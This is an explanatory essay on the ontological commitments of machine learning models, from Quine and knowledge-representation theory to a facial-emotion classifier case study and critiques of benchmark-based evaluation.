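# Ontological commitments in machine learning and their evaluation beyond task performance

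## What it means for a learned model to have ontological commitments

An ontology is a view of what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they relate to one another. A railway timetable's ontology includes trains, stations, platforms and times, but not passengers' moods. The ontological commitments of a theory, representation or model are whatever it must treat as existing, or as distinct, to work as it does. Machine learning models have such commitments even when nobody has written them down. For example, a program that sorts photographs of skin into "benign" and "malignant" distinguishes only two kinds of lesion.

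Developers usually judge a model by its task performance, meaning how well its outputs score on a defined task. It is less clear whether a good score also reveals the model's commitments, or whether finding them requires examining the model's internals or design. Philosophers and engineers have given different answers, largely because they mean different things by "commitment".

### How a network is trained

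Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which turn one list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) into another (such as a score for each category) by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result, a = g(w·x + b), is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that image networks generally place similar things at nearby points in this space.

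Training sets the weights. *The New Associationism* (2026) defines supervised learning as learning from pairs of an input and a label; when the labels are discrete categories, the task is classification. The developers choose a loss function, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the labels. Gradient descent then calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, applies it, and repeats the process many times. Afterwards, the developers test the network on held-out data, examples not used in training, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

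Training examples alone never determine how a network should treat a new example. Suppose every frog in a collection of photographs sits by a pond and every horse stands in a field. A network could tell them apart by the shape of the animal or by the scenery, and either way it would fit the data. Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning system to generalise in some ways rather than others when the data allow several. Much of it comes from the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it tends to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. Every learning system has such tendencies. *Position* (2026), a paper on learning from unlabelled images, accepts that learning without assumptions is neither feasible nor desirable, and argues that the assumptions should therefore be stated openly, because otherwise it is hard to analyse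 why a method works or when it will fail.

A model's ontological commitments overlap with its inductive bias, which matters where the data leave a choice open. But the commitments also include distinctions that were never open to choice, such as those in the list of labels.

### Quine's criterion

The standard philosophical account comes from Willard Van Orman Quine's *On What There Is* (1948), which sets out a way to establish what a theory requires to exist without first settling what does exist. Names are a poor guide, since one can sensibly deny that Pegasus exists without there being a Pegasus to deny. Quine instead used bound variables, the "something" and "everything" of ordinary speech, which logicians write as ∃x and ∀x. A theory is committed to exactly the entities that its bound variables must be able to refer to for the theory to be true. For example, a theory that contains ∃x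 Electron(x) is true only if the possible values of x include an electron, so it is committed to electrons.

Two of Quine's examples show the fine distinctions his test makes. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs to exist, but not a further entity, whiteness, that they share. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does require species, which are abstract entities, unless someone finds a paraphrase that avoids them. Quine added that the test shows what a doctrine requires to exist, which is a separate question from what does exist.

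The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* explains that Quine's criterion applies, strictly speaking, to interpreted sentences in first-order logic, and to people only through the theories they accept. Someone must first translate a theory stated in ordinary language into first-order logic, and on Quine's considered view the theory's proponent incurs the commitment only if she accepts the translation.

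A trained network consists of weights and a rule for combining them. It contains no quantified sentences, since it has no variables that range over anything and no statements that could be true or false. An engineer could translate it into a sentence such as "for every image there is exactly one emotion that the face shows", which commits to the existence of emotions. But a second engineer could write "for every image there is exactly one of seven labels that annotators would most often choose", which fits the same weights without that commitment, and the network can neither accept nor reject either translation. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which reads machine learning through Martin Heidegger, contrasts Newtonian mechanics, which people can debate explicitly, with a trained network, whose metaphysics is implicit and shows only in its effects.

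Sentences would not remove every difficulty either. Gibson, in *Quine on Matters Ontological*, lists among Quine's doctrines the view that reference is indeterminate.

Quine also separated a theory's ontology from what he called its ideology, the concepts it can express. A classifier's label set resembles an ideology at least as much as an ontology, because it determines which distinctions the classifier can draw. Writers on AI have mostly used "ontological commitment" broadly enough to cover both.

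### Definitions made for artificial intelligence

In the early 1990s, the term "ontological commitment" was useful to researchers who built knowledge-based software, because they specified by hand what their programs would reason about, and different specifications produced different programs. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, argued that every representation leaves out most of the world, so choosing one means choosing what to attend to and what to ignore. They compared these commitments to a strong pair of glasses, which sharpens one part of the scene and blurs the rest. For example, an engineer can usefully describe the same circuit in two ways. One description treats it as components joined by connections along which signals pass instantly. In the other, an electrodynamic description, signals take time to travel, and a resistor is a stretch of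 material that a wave crosses rather than a single component with an input and an output.

Commitments of this sort accumulate in layers. The builders of Internist, an early program for medical diagnosis, chose to store knowledge in frames, a format that suggests prototypes and hierarchies. They then chose diseases as the prototypes, arranged them mainly by organ system, and still had to decide which diseases to include and where to put them. Davis and colleagues admitted in a footnote that "ontological commitment" might not be quite the right phrase, because they were writing about how to view the world and wanted to avoid claims about what exists.

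*Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) defines ontological commitment for separate programs that exchange knowledge. These programs must use their shared terms consistently, but they can store different facts and represent them differently. An agent is committed to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the ontology's definitions. This definition rests on computer scientist Allen Newell's concept of the knowledge level, at which an observer credits an agent with knowing something if it acts as if it had the information, whatever symbols it uses internally. For a program, the relevant actions are its responses to assertions and queries. It may leave queries unanswered, as long as it does not contradict the definitions.

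Gruber also advised designers to make only the ontological commitments that sharing knowledge requires. In one of his own examples, the first definition of "physical quantity" required a double-precision number and a unit from a fixed list of seven. He removed both requirements because the number format was a detail of the computer encoding and the concept of a quantity does not depend on a particular set of units.

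Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta (1994), in *Formalizing Ontological Commitments*, found Quine's criterion too weak for their purposes and Gruber's too syntactic. Their example is the statement that a red apple exists, ∃x(Ax ∧ Rx). The formula treats "apple" and "red" alike, but being an apple is part of what makes the thing what it is and lets us count it, whereas the same thing could stop being red. The formula also allows an odd reading in which it is about instances of redness that have the property of being apples. They objected to Gruber's criterion because an English and an Italian vocabulary should be able to share a commitment, which is impossible if commitment means consistency with one particular set of terms.

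*Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (Guarino, 1998) defines ontological commitment formally. The definition starts with a domain D, such as some blocks on a table, and a set W of possible worlds, here all the ways of arranging the blocks. An ordinary relation is a list of the cases where it holds, such as on = {(a, b)}. A conceptual relation is a function ρ: W → 2^(Dⁿ) that gives such a list for every world, where n is the number of things related. A conceptualisation C = ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩ consists of the domain, the worlds and a set ℜ of conceptual relations. An ontological commitment for a language is a pair K = ⟨C, ℑ⟩, where ℑ maps each name in the vocabulary to an object in D and each predicate to a conceptual relation in ℜ. The intended models of the language are the interpretations that agree with K in some possible world.

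Guarino also points out that a commitment cannot, in general, be reconstructed from its intended models, which matters for anyone who hopes to infer commitments from evidence. If block a is on block b at the left end of the table in one world and at the right end in another, both worlds give on = {(a, b)}. The same model fits both, so the correspondence between worlds and lists is lost. Guarino suggested enriching the domain, for instance by adding locations, so that each model shows which world it describes. The distinction between a list and a rule is still useful, although Neuhaus, in *On the Definition of ‘Ontology’*, gives six arguments against a later version of the account, which he thinks has technical flaws and relies on implausible assumptions about conceptualisations.

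### What behaviour could reveal

Gruber defines a commitment as a pattern in what an agent does. An observer who saw all of a network's responses could therefore know all of its commitments, and two networks that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same commitments. Real tests cover a tiny share of possible inputs and can miss a great deal, but the solution is more and better tests. If every frog in the held-out photographs is by a pond, we cannot tell from them whether the network uses shape or scenery. We could find out by testing it on a photograph of a frog in a field.

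If commitments depend instead on a network's internal states and how it uses them, behavioural tests may not be enough to identify them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, follows the philosopher Harding in counting activations as representations only if they carry information, the network uses them, and they can misrepresent. Two networks could in principle give the same output for every input but meet such conditions with quite different internal states, in which case no behavioural test would distinguish them.

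Guarino's distinction adds a further complication. Labelled photographs supply a list of which faces are "angry" and which are not, but the commitment lies in the rule, which also covers circumstances that did not arise. Accuracy measures only how closely the classifier's list matches the annotators' list on the pictures collected. New pictures can help, because "angry" and "frowning" might pick out the same faces in one collection and different faces in the next. But a furious woman and an actress playing one can produce the same picture. As in the blocks example, one model then fits two states of affairs, and no response to the picture can show which of them the designers meant by "angry".

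### Whose commitments

Researchers disagree partly because they attribute ontological commitments to four different things: a model's design, its trained internals, the text it produces, and the researchers who describe it.

The design includes the labels, input format, architecture and loss, all of which people choose before training starts. It has close counterparts to the layers of commitment that Davis and colleagues found in Internist. Anyone with the documentation can identify many of these commitments, which hold whether training goes well or badly.

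Keser and colleagues try to extract a hierarchy of categories from a network's trained internals, meaning its weights and the activations they produce. They use networks that map images and captions to matching vectors. They enter class names as text, cluster the resulting vectors into a hierarchy, and label each cluster with the nearest term from a bank of concepts. In their example, the labels are frog, cat, dog and horse. With these same labels, a network might separate the three mammals from the amphibian, or it might group the animals by the usual background of their photographs. The paper uses an accuracy score to measure how well the extracted hierarchies agree with human categories. On ten everyday classes, a hierarchy from a large network with a tuned prompt scored 92 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for one from a smaller network.

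So researchers can examine more than a network's outward effects. But the method adds commitments of its own, because the researchers supply the class names and the concept bank. Hierarchical clustering also returns a tree for any set of points, whether or not the network uses one.

Language models produce sentences, so a relative of Quine's criterion can be applied to their output. In *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) define a text as committed to a category K if the text logically entails that Ks exist. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions such as how a monkey differs from a hammer, and noted the categories that appeared in the answers without prompting, in this case "living organism" and "inanimate object". They found a fairly stable core, with a division between concrete and abstract entities near the top, but also contradictions. In one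 session, the answers described national flags as having both physical and abstract characteristics, and then as physical and not abstract. When they asked directly which categories the model used, it returned categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily those in its other replies.

Köhler and Neuhaus conclude that crediting the model itself with an ontology would be a category mistake, so they assign the commitments to the text. ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may contradict themselves less, but the definition applies to any text, whatever its source.

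Finally, researchers bring their own commitments when they describe a model. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, reviews two decades of work on representation learning and interpretability and analyses the assumptions in five influential papers by three criteria: entity elimination (roughly, whether individual things are replaced by relations), the source of structure, and its mode of existence. Hubert Dreyfus and Philip Agre's older critiques of AI also targeted researchers' assumptions.

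### Values and statistics

Value judgements can mix with ontological commitments and are easy to mistake for them. The builders of a diagnostic program must decide what counts as a disease, and Davis and colleagues name alcoholism, homosexuality and chronic fatigue syndrome as cases where that decision is both fundamental and contested. They describe a disease as an abnormal state requiring cure, so the category already contains a view about what ought to be done. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) cites the computer scientists Vinay Uday Prabhu and Abeba Birhane for the view that categories obscure the political and moral reasoning behind them. The two kinds of question can still be separated, since two people may agree that a system treats anger and fear as distinct states but disagree about whether an employer should be allowed to use it.

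Statistical assumptions concern how the data came about. A very common one is that the examples, including the held-out ones, are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn separately from the same source. If someone took a random sample of portraits and labelled each with the sitter's star sign, this assumption could hold even if the twelve labels marked no difference between faces. Including ten photographs of the same man in a dataset would violate independence, but it would not help settle whether anger is a single kind of state.

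### Seven emotions in a cropped face

*Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) reports on a facial expression recognition contest for which the organisers created a dataset. The data consisted of 28,709 face images, each 48 by 48 pixels, in seven categories: angry, disgust, fear, happy, sad, surprise and neutral. There were 3,589 images for validation and testing. The winning entry, described in *Deep Learning using Linear Support Vector Machines* (2013), was a convolutional network topped with linear classifiers, each separating one category from all the others. It scored 71.2 per cent on the private test set, and the same paper gives human performance as roughly 65 to 68 per cent.

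It is tempting to conclude that the network recognised emotions better than people do. That conclusion needs a good deal besides the score.

The contest's designers chose the label list. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) names four category schemes commonly used in emotion software, including psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions and GoEmotions, which has 27. The contest used Ekman's six plus "neutral"; labelling the same faces with GoEmotions would have produced a different dataset. The classifiers on top of the model score the labels, and the model outputs only the highest-scoring one, so a face that mixes fear and surprise gets a single label. In a plain version of this set-up, mistaking fear for surprise is also penalized as heavily as mistaking it for happiness, so all pairs of emotions count as equally different. Cropping the images to the face removes posture, other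 people and the occasion, and using still images removes movement.

We can infer little from the score about the trained network's internals. Seven outputs do not imply seven corresponding states in the earlier layers. The network might use something like the units of the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each facial movement (AU12 is pulling up the lip corners), and combine them into emotions only at the last step. It might also rely on head angle or glasses, if these happened to correlate with certain labels in the dataset.

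The classifier produces no text, but the software around it may turn a score into a sentence. "This man is angry" entails that there is an angry man. It does not commit us to anger as an entity, just as Quine argued that "Some dogs are white" does not commit us to whiteness as one. "Anger is the strongest of his emotions" does commit us to emotions as entities, because it ranges over them and ranks them. The same score could produce either sentence, depending on how a programmer worded the template.

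In their account of the winning entry, the researchers refer to types of expression, which is cautious because an expression is something on the face. Calling the same system "emotion recognition" adds a claim about an inner state. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), about an art installation on emotion software, objects to this step and describes such output as "a physical measurement, renamed as an emotion". The 2013 paper makes a less visible commitment when it attributes the modest human score partly to label noise. Noise is a departure from the correct label, so the term presupposes that each face has one.

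Before anyone measures accuracy, then, the claim that this classifier recognises emotions already assumes that:

- emotions fall into kinds, and the kinds are the same from one person to the next;
- the seven headings cover every face in the collection, and "neutral" is a state on a par with the other six;
- a face shows one emotion at a time;
- what a person feels shows on the face;
- a small, still, cropped image keeps enough of what shows;
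- annotators can tell the emotion from that image, so that their label can serve as the correct answer;
- differences of age, identity or lighting make no difference to the emotion.

Psychologists dispute several assumptions behind emotion recognition. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) notes that emotion recognition methods commonly assume a link between inner states and outward signals, and that brain imaging has found no distinct "neural fingerprint" for each basic emotion. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) presents Ekman's theory alongside the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that the brain assembles emotions from culturally learned concepts and has no fixed circuit for each one. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a third position, in which elements of an expression result from particular appraisals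 of a situation, and observers infer the appraisals first and the emotion category afterwards. If this is right, the label "fear" on a photograph records the last step of an observer's inference.

Experimental evidence casts doubt on the contest's seven categories, though it does not show that faces are uninformative. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only their expressions of fear, happiness and surprise reached even moderate reliability, and viewers judged the photographs differently when they also had the scenario, the kind of context that cropping removes. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. By contrast, *How emotion is experienced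 and expressed in multiple cultures*, which draws on 45,231 videos of people's reactions, finds that facial expressions do differentiate emotional experiences, but it describes them along 12 dimensions rather than the contest's seven categories.

The more modest claim that the network predicts which of seven labels a face carries in this collection avoids most of these assumptions. It requires only that the labels follow some regular pattern and that the pictures contain enough of it. The contest tested this claim directly, and the network would have scored 71.2 per cent against those labels whichever theory of emotion is true.

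## What published evaluations measure

Most machine learning papers do not assess the ontological commitments of the models they present. Like the organisers of the emotion contest, researchers usually take a list of labels as given and count how often the model's output matches them. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from surveys of how researchers score models and build benchmarks, each of which is a fixed task, dataset and metric for scoring and ranking models.

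### Two hundred papers

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 language papers from the 2017 to 2021 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and 100 computer vision papers from conferences between 2019 and 2021. It recorded which metrics each paper used, where its test data came from, and how far it analysed errors and uncertainty.

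Of the 200 papers, 195 evaluated a machine learning model. Of these, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and only 53 used data from a different one, so at least 33 used both. Thirty-one papers reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars. Concrete examples of a model's behaviour and analyses of its mistakes were both uncommon.

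Test data from the training distribution may not show which cue a model relies on. Data from a different distribution can be more informative. In one paper from the sample, for instance, a model trained on texts about earthquakes was tested on texts about floods. Such tests usually keep the original labels, though, so they can show whether a model's categories carry over to new material but not whether the categories were good. Error bars don't show this either, because they measure how much a score might vary by chance. Even a very precise score would not show whether anger, for example, is a single kind of state.

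### Six steps from a setting to a score

Hutchinson and colleagues identified six assumptions someone would have to make to treat accuracy on a test sample as a sign that a model suits a particular use. Each assumption replaces a question with an easier one.

Suppose a school is deciding whether to install the contest's emotion classifier in its classrooms, to spot pupils in distress. It needs to understand how the model will interact with its surroundings, or "ecosystem". The first assumption, consequentialism, is that only the model's effects matter:

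Understand(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Model + Ecosystem)

The school would then ignore how the developers obtained their training photographs and whether parents had a say. The next assumption, abstractability from context, is that everything relevant to the effects is contained in the inputs X, the true labels Y and the model's predictions Ŷ:

Utility(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y)

An evaluation of a classroom emotion classifier reduces each situation to a photograph and one correct label, Y. It leaves out the child's reasons for being upset, the teacher who receives an alert, and the classmates who may learn to keep their faces still for the camera. Hutchinson and colleagues object to treating the truth about each case as single and knowable, even in social matters that people from different cultures may interpret differently. Most of the ontological assumptions behind the claim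 that the classifier recognises emotions come from treating Y as the correct answer. We could avoid them by defining Y as only "the label an annotator chose", but then the school would learn less about distress from the evaluation.

Ŷ similarly reduces the model's output to the winning label, so a network that gives a face 51 per cent for fear and 49 per cent for surprise looks the same as one that gives it 99 and 1. Ŷ also leaves out how each network reached the label. Even Gruber's behavioural definition of commitment covers all of a program's observable actions, and Ŷ is a small part of those. There may be good reasons to judge a model by its outputs alone, but researchers who evaluate models this way adopt that position without arguing for it.

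In classification, the labels Y and the predictions Ŷ take their values from the same list of categories. Comparing them can therefore show that a network misclassified the emotion in a face, but not whether the categories themselves are wrong. If "anger" covers two quite different states, the labels and the predictions both merge them, and the score does not fall.

The other four assumptions complete the journey to a single number. Input myopia drops the inputs once the model has used them:

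Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y)

Without X, nobody can check whether the errors fall mainly on certain pupils. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system, for which missing a pedestrian on the pavement is much less serious than missing one crossing the road.

Quantifiability turns the effect on each person into a number and then averages the numbers. With lower-case letters for a single case and E for the average:

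Utility(ŷ, y) ∈ ℝ, and Utility(Ŷ, Y) ≈ E[Utility(ŷ, y)]

The assumption of equivalent failures makes each of those numbers 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it does not:

Utility(ŷ, y) ≈ 1(ŷ = y)

Missing a frightened child now costs the same as mistaking a happy one for a surprised one. The average of all the ones and zeros is P(ŷ = y), the probability that the model is right. Finally, test data validity lets a sample stand in for the classroom, with primes marking the sample's labels and predictions:

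P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

The right-hand side is the accuracy that papers report.

Few researchers would accept the whole chain of assumptions if they saw it written out, and Hutchinson and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They argue that even sophisticated evaluations drop only one or two of the assumptions and keep the others. Researchers who test robustness on unfamiliar data reject test data validity. Some fairness studies consider the inputs again to compare groups of people, and count different kinds of error separately. But none of the paper's examples drops the assumption of abstractability from context, so all of them still use a single true label and a bare prediction. The paper does suggest ways to rely less on the single label, such as reporting results separately for annotators from different backgrounds.

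The standard practice is reasonable for many academic papers, because they are about learning algorithms rather than any particular use. Someone comparing two algorithms wants to know which generalises better, and accuracy on new data from the same source is a fair measure of that. The six assumptions are needed when someone reads the score as evidence about a classroom.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

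Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that people use it to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People use the score mainly to infer a hidden property, such as reasoning or safety, which is called a construct. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers cannot observe personality directly.

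Researchers can check construct validity by asking whether a test's questions cover all the important aspects of the construct, whether its scores predict later performance, and whether the scores correlate with those from tests of similar properties but not with those from tests of different ones. These checks are the closest ordinary evaluation comes to examining ontology, because they can show that "reasoning" is several things or that two tests with different names measure the same thing. However, they apply to the categories behind the test, which may differ from the ones the model uses.

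*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 conference articles. The 29 expert reviewers found that 78.2 per cent of the articles defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but considered 47.8 per cent of those definitions contested. Only about four in ten articles therefore had a widely agreed definition. Of all 445 articles, 53.4 per cent gave some justification for treating their benchmark as a valid measure, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

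Some benchmark builders do consider conceptual questions, but 53.4 per cent is a generous figure because it includes cases where the builders merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a widely used set of maths problems. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school maths.

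| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Its builders define it as informal reasoning, tested through arithmetic problems, but do not assess reading comprehension and logical reasoning separately |
| Measure only that phenomenon | The problems also require calculation; the builders gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Construct a representative dataset | Question writers worked from varied prompts and annotators checked reliability; reworded versions of the questions would help |
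| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The builders wrote new questions, so this problem does not arise |
| Prepare for contamination (test questions leaking into training data) | It needs a held-out set of questions; scores drop significantly on similar new ones |
| Use statistics to compare models | The builders report several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse errors | They did not, though other researchers later classified the errors |
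| Justify construct validity | They compare it with earlier maths datasets, but do not explain how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

The first, second and last recommendations are the most relevant to ontology. GSM8K could fully meet the other five without settling whether "logical reasoning" is one ability or whether the benchmark's problems require it.

Published scores often come with less information about a benchmark than the original benchmark paper provides. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 100,000 reported results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked each benchmark's record against a list of fields that includes its goals, the definition of its construct and its known limitations. The median record was 10.7 per cent complete. That figure probably understates how well benchmark builders document their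 work, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card for the system to draw on. The missing information may be in a paper, but it is not reported with the score.

### Benchmarks presented as general

A narrow test can support a narrow claim well. Problems grow when researchers treat a benchmark as a measure of vision or language understanding in general. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure such general abilities, because every dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world.

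ImageNet, the image collection that did much to launch modern deep learning, is one of Raji and colleagues' two main examples. Its creators wanted to cover the whole world of objects, and took their categories from WordNet, an English-language hierarchy of words that linguists had built for another purpose. They used twelve of its branches, including mammal, vehicle, musical instrument, geological formation and fruit. Some of the resulting labels are individual dog breeds, and one is "New Zealand beach". Raji and colleagues report that the creators gave little thought to whether particular words made sense as image categories, and that critics later found derogatory terms among the labels for people. A classifier trained on these labels learns WordNet's distinctions, and its benchmark score measures how well it reproduces them.

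The pictures also reflect assumptions. About 45 per cent of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures for "wedding" and for an everyday word like "spice".

Their other main example is GLUE, a set of language tasks that its creators described as a test of general language understanding. The creators gathered about 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and format. The selected tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires. They also combined knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no obvious limit.

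Raji and colleagues draw on a distinction between defining a task by describing it and defining it by a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs. This resembles Guarino's distinction between a rule and a list. Machine learning researchers tend to let the dataset define the task. "Recognising objects" then means agreeing with ImageNet's labels, and a disagreement about what the task should be looks like an error on the test.

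*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* is a position paper. It makes a stronger case that general claims go beyond what the datasets can support than that the datasets misdirected research. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful and that ImageNet contributed a great deal to deep learning. A benchmark with an arbitrary list of categories can still identify better learning methods, as long as those methods also work on other lists. For broader questions, the paper recommends other forms of evaluation, including systematic test suites, error analysis and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. Most of these still examine behaviour, but in more detail than an average score does.

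### Several abilities in one score

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, is a method for finding out which abilities a benchmark's questions depend on. It uses item response theory, a technique from psychological testing that estimates the test-takers' abilities and the properties of the questions together. In a common version with several abilities, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

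P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·θ − d))

θ is a list of the model's abilities, a is how strongly the question depends on each of them, and d is the question's difficulty. Researchers fit these values to a large table of right and wrong answers. If models that do well on one group of questions also tend to do well on another, the method explains both results with the same ability.

Ai2 analyzed results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without information about what each benchmark was for, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but some did not. Researchers usually class BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, as a safety benchmark, but performance on it was associated mostly with general reasoning. One of its questions describes a grandfather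 and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who before any bias about age can show. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and counts a failure to provide it as the desired response. Models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower on it.

Ai2 points out that these findings do not necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed, since a score can be useful even if it combines several abilities. But a low BBQ score that looks like prejudice could come from a model failing to keep track of the grandfather.

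Ai2 chose six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten from its own safety suite, so a division between reasoning and safety is unsurprising, although it reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. The two dimensions do not show how many abilities language models have, because the number that emerges depends on which questions and models the researchers include. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied similar methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They consider aggregated safety scores hard to interpret, partly because the benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. According to a post about the paper, 1 to 3 per cent of the questions were enough to predict how models performed.

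Such an analysis works from differences between models, so an ability that all 100 had to the same degree would not appear as a dimension. A dimension that does appear summarises a pattern across models and need not correspond to any state inside one of them. Behaviour can still provide evidence that a benchmark measures more than one thing, which an average score cannot do.

### Counting research on internals

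These surveys all concern metrics, benchmarks and reporting. No survey appears to count how many machine learning papers examine a model's internals or state its conceptual assumptions. Culcu's review examines researchers' assumptions closely, but in only five papers. The claim that ordinary evaluation neglects ontological commitments is therefore an inference from what researchers measure and report.

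The nearest thing to a count is in another 2026 position paper, this one on explainability. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues collected 617 papers on explaining models from the leading conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent. About 19 per cent of the papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network, and 31 per cent were about explanations in terms of concepts. The categories overlap, and the percentages apply only to explainability papers, not to machine learning research as a whole.

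Still, hundreds of papers in about two years make up a substantial field. ACL also made explainability the special theme of its 2026 conference and asked for work on models' internal workings, in addition to its regular interpretability track. Some developers now use interpretability when they assess new models. The charge of neglect therefore applies to standard model evaluation, where researchers report a benchmark score, not to machine learning research in general.

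Research on internals can also leave conceptual questions unexamined. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

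## The argument that predictive performance is enough

There is a serious argument for judging models by their outputs alone. It has four premises:

1. The aim of a model is prediction, so a model need not describe what exists.
2. Learning from data removes the need to choose an ontology.
3. Competition on benchmarks tracks progress even when single scores mislead.
4. Any representational fault that matters will show up as a performance fault somewhere.

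If all four premises hold, an evaluator who tests performance widely enough has no separate reason to examine a model's ontological commitments. Each has support in the literature, though a writer who defends one may well reject another.

### Prediction as the aim

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman pictured nature as a black box that takes in variables x and produces a response y. One culture of statisticians assumes a model of what is inside the box, for example that y is a weighted sum of the x's plus random noise. They estimate the weights and read them as facts about nature. The other culture treats the contents as unknown and looks for any function f(x) that predicts y well on new cases. Breiman sided with the second. He complained that the first culture's conclusions were about its own models rather than nature, and that its members usually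 checked those models against the data they already had instead of testing their predictions.

Breiman still wanted to learn about nature, and thought accurate predictors were the better way to do it. Instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for prediction and need not describe what exists, goes further. *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (Hooker and Hooker, 2018) sets out how strong a case machine learning makes for instrumentalism. Hooker and Hooker call the output of a learning algorithm "naked prediction", meaning numbers with no ontological interpretation. If those numbers are accurate, they argue, any further aim for science must add something that prediction does not.

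Interpretable models, whose parts stand for things and processes in the system, seem to add a good deal to prediction. An astronomer who knows the law of gravity from our solar system can apply it directly to any other. But using the law, for instance to steer a spacecraft, requires only the right output for each input, which a good enough learning algorithm could also supply. A theory also describes what could and could not happen, which a record of inputs and outputs does not. The instrumentalist can answer that this knowledge makes prediction easier for human beings and is otherwise dispensable. Hooker and Hooker also expect a learner's predictions to converge on those of a true model as the data grow, so accuracy would not distinguish the two approaches in the long run.

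Hooker and Hooker find one case where the instrumentalist's answer may fail. Some systems bifurcate: their behaviour changes sharply in kind. A ruler squeezed from both ends, for example, stays straight until the load reaches a critical value, then buckles to one side. Tiny differences can decide what happens, and every computer rounds its numbers, so a learning algorithm may be unable to capture such changes. Hooker and Hooker do not consider this argument final. It is also a weak argument for interpretable models in particular, since rounding would equally affect a program that simulates the ruler from the laws of mechanics.

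The remaining reason to care about ontology is that understanding what exists is worthwhile for its own sake, as Hooker and Hooker believe. Suppose Newton had been unable to deduce the law of gravity but had a learning algorithm and astronomical data. The algorithm might have predicted the planets' motions using numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print, and Newton could not have recovered the inverse-square law from them. This defence of realism concedes a lot, because it treats ontology as a separate good that a physicist may care about but a delivery company may not.

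Hogg and Villar's *Position: Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024) argues that prediction always involves assumptions. In their view, machine learning makes strong assumptions about what exists (only data) and what makes a model good (accuracy on held-out data). Both conflict with how natural scientists work. An astronomer, for example, uses brightness readings as evidence because she wants to learn about the star itself.

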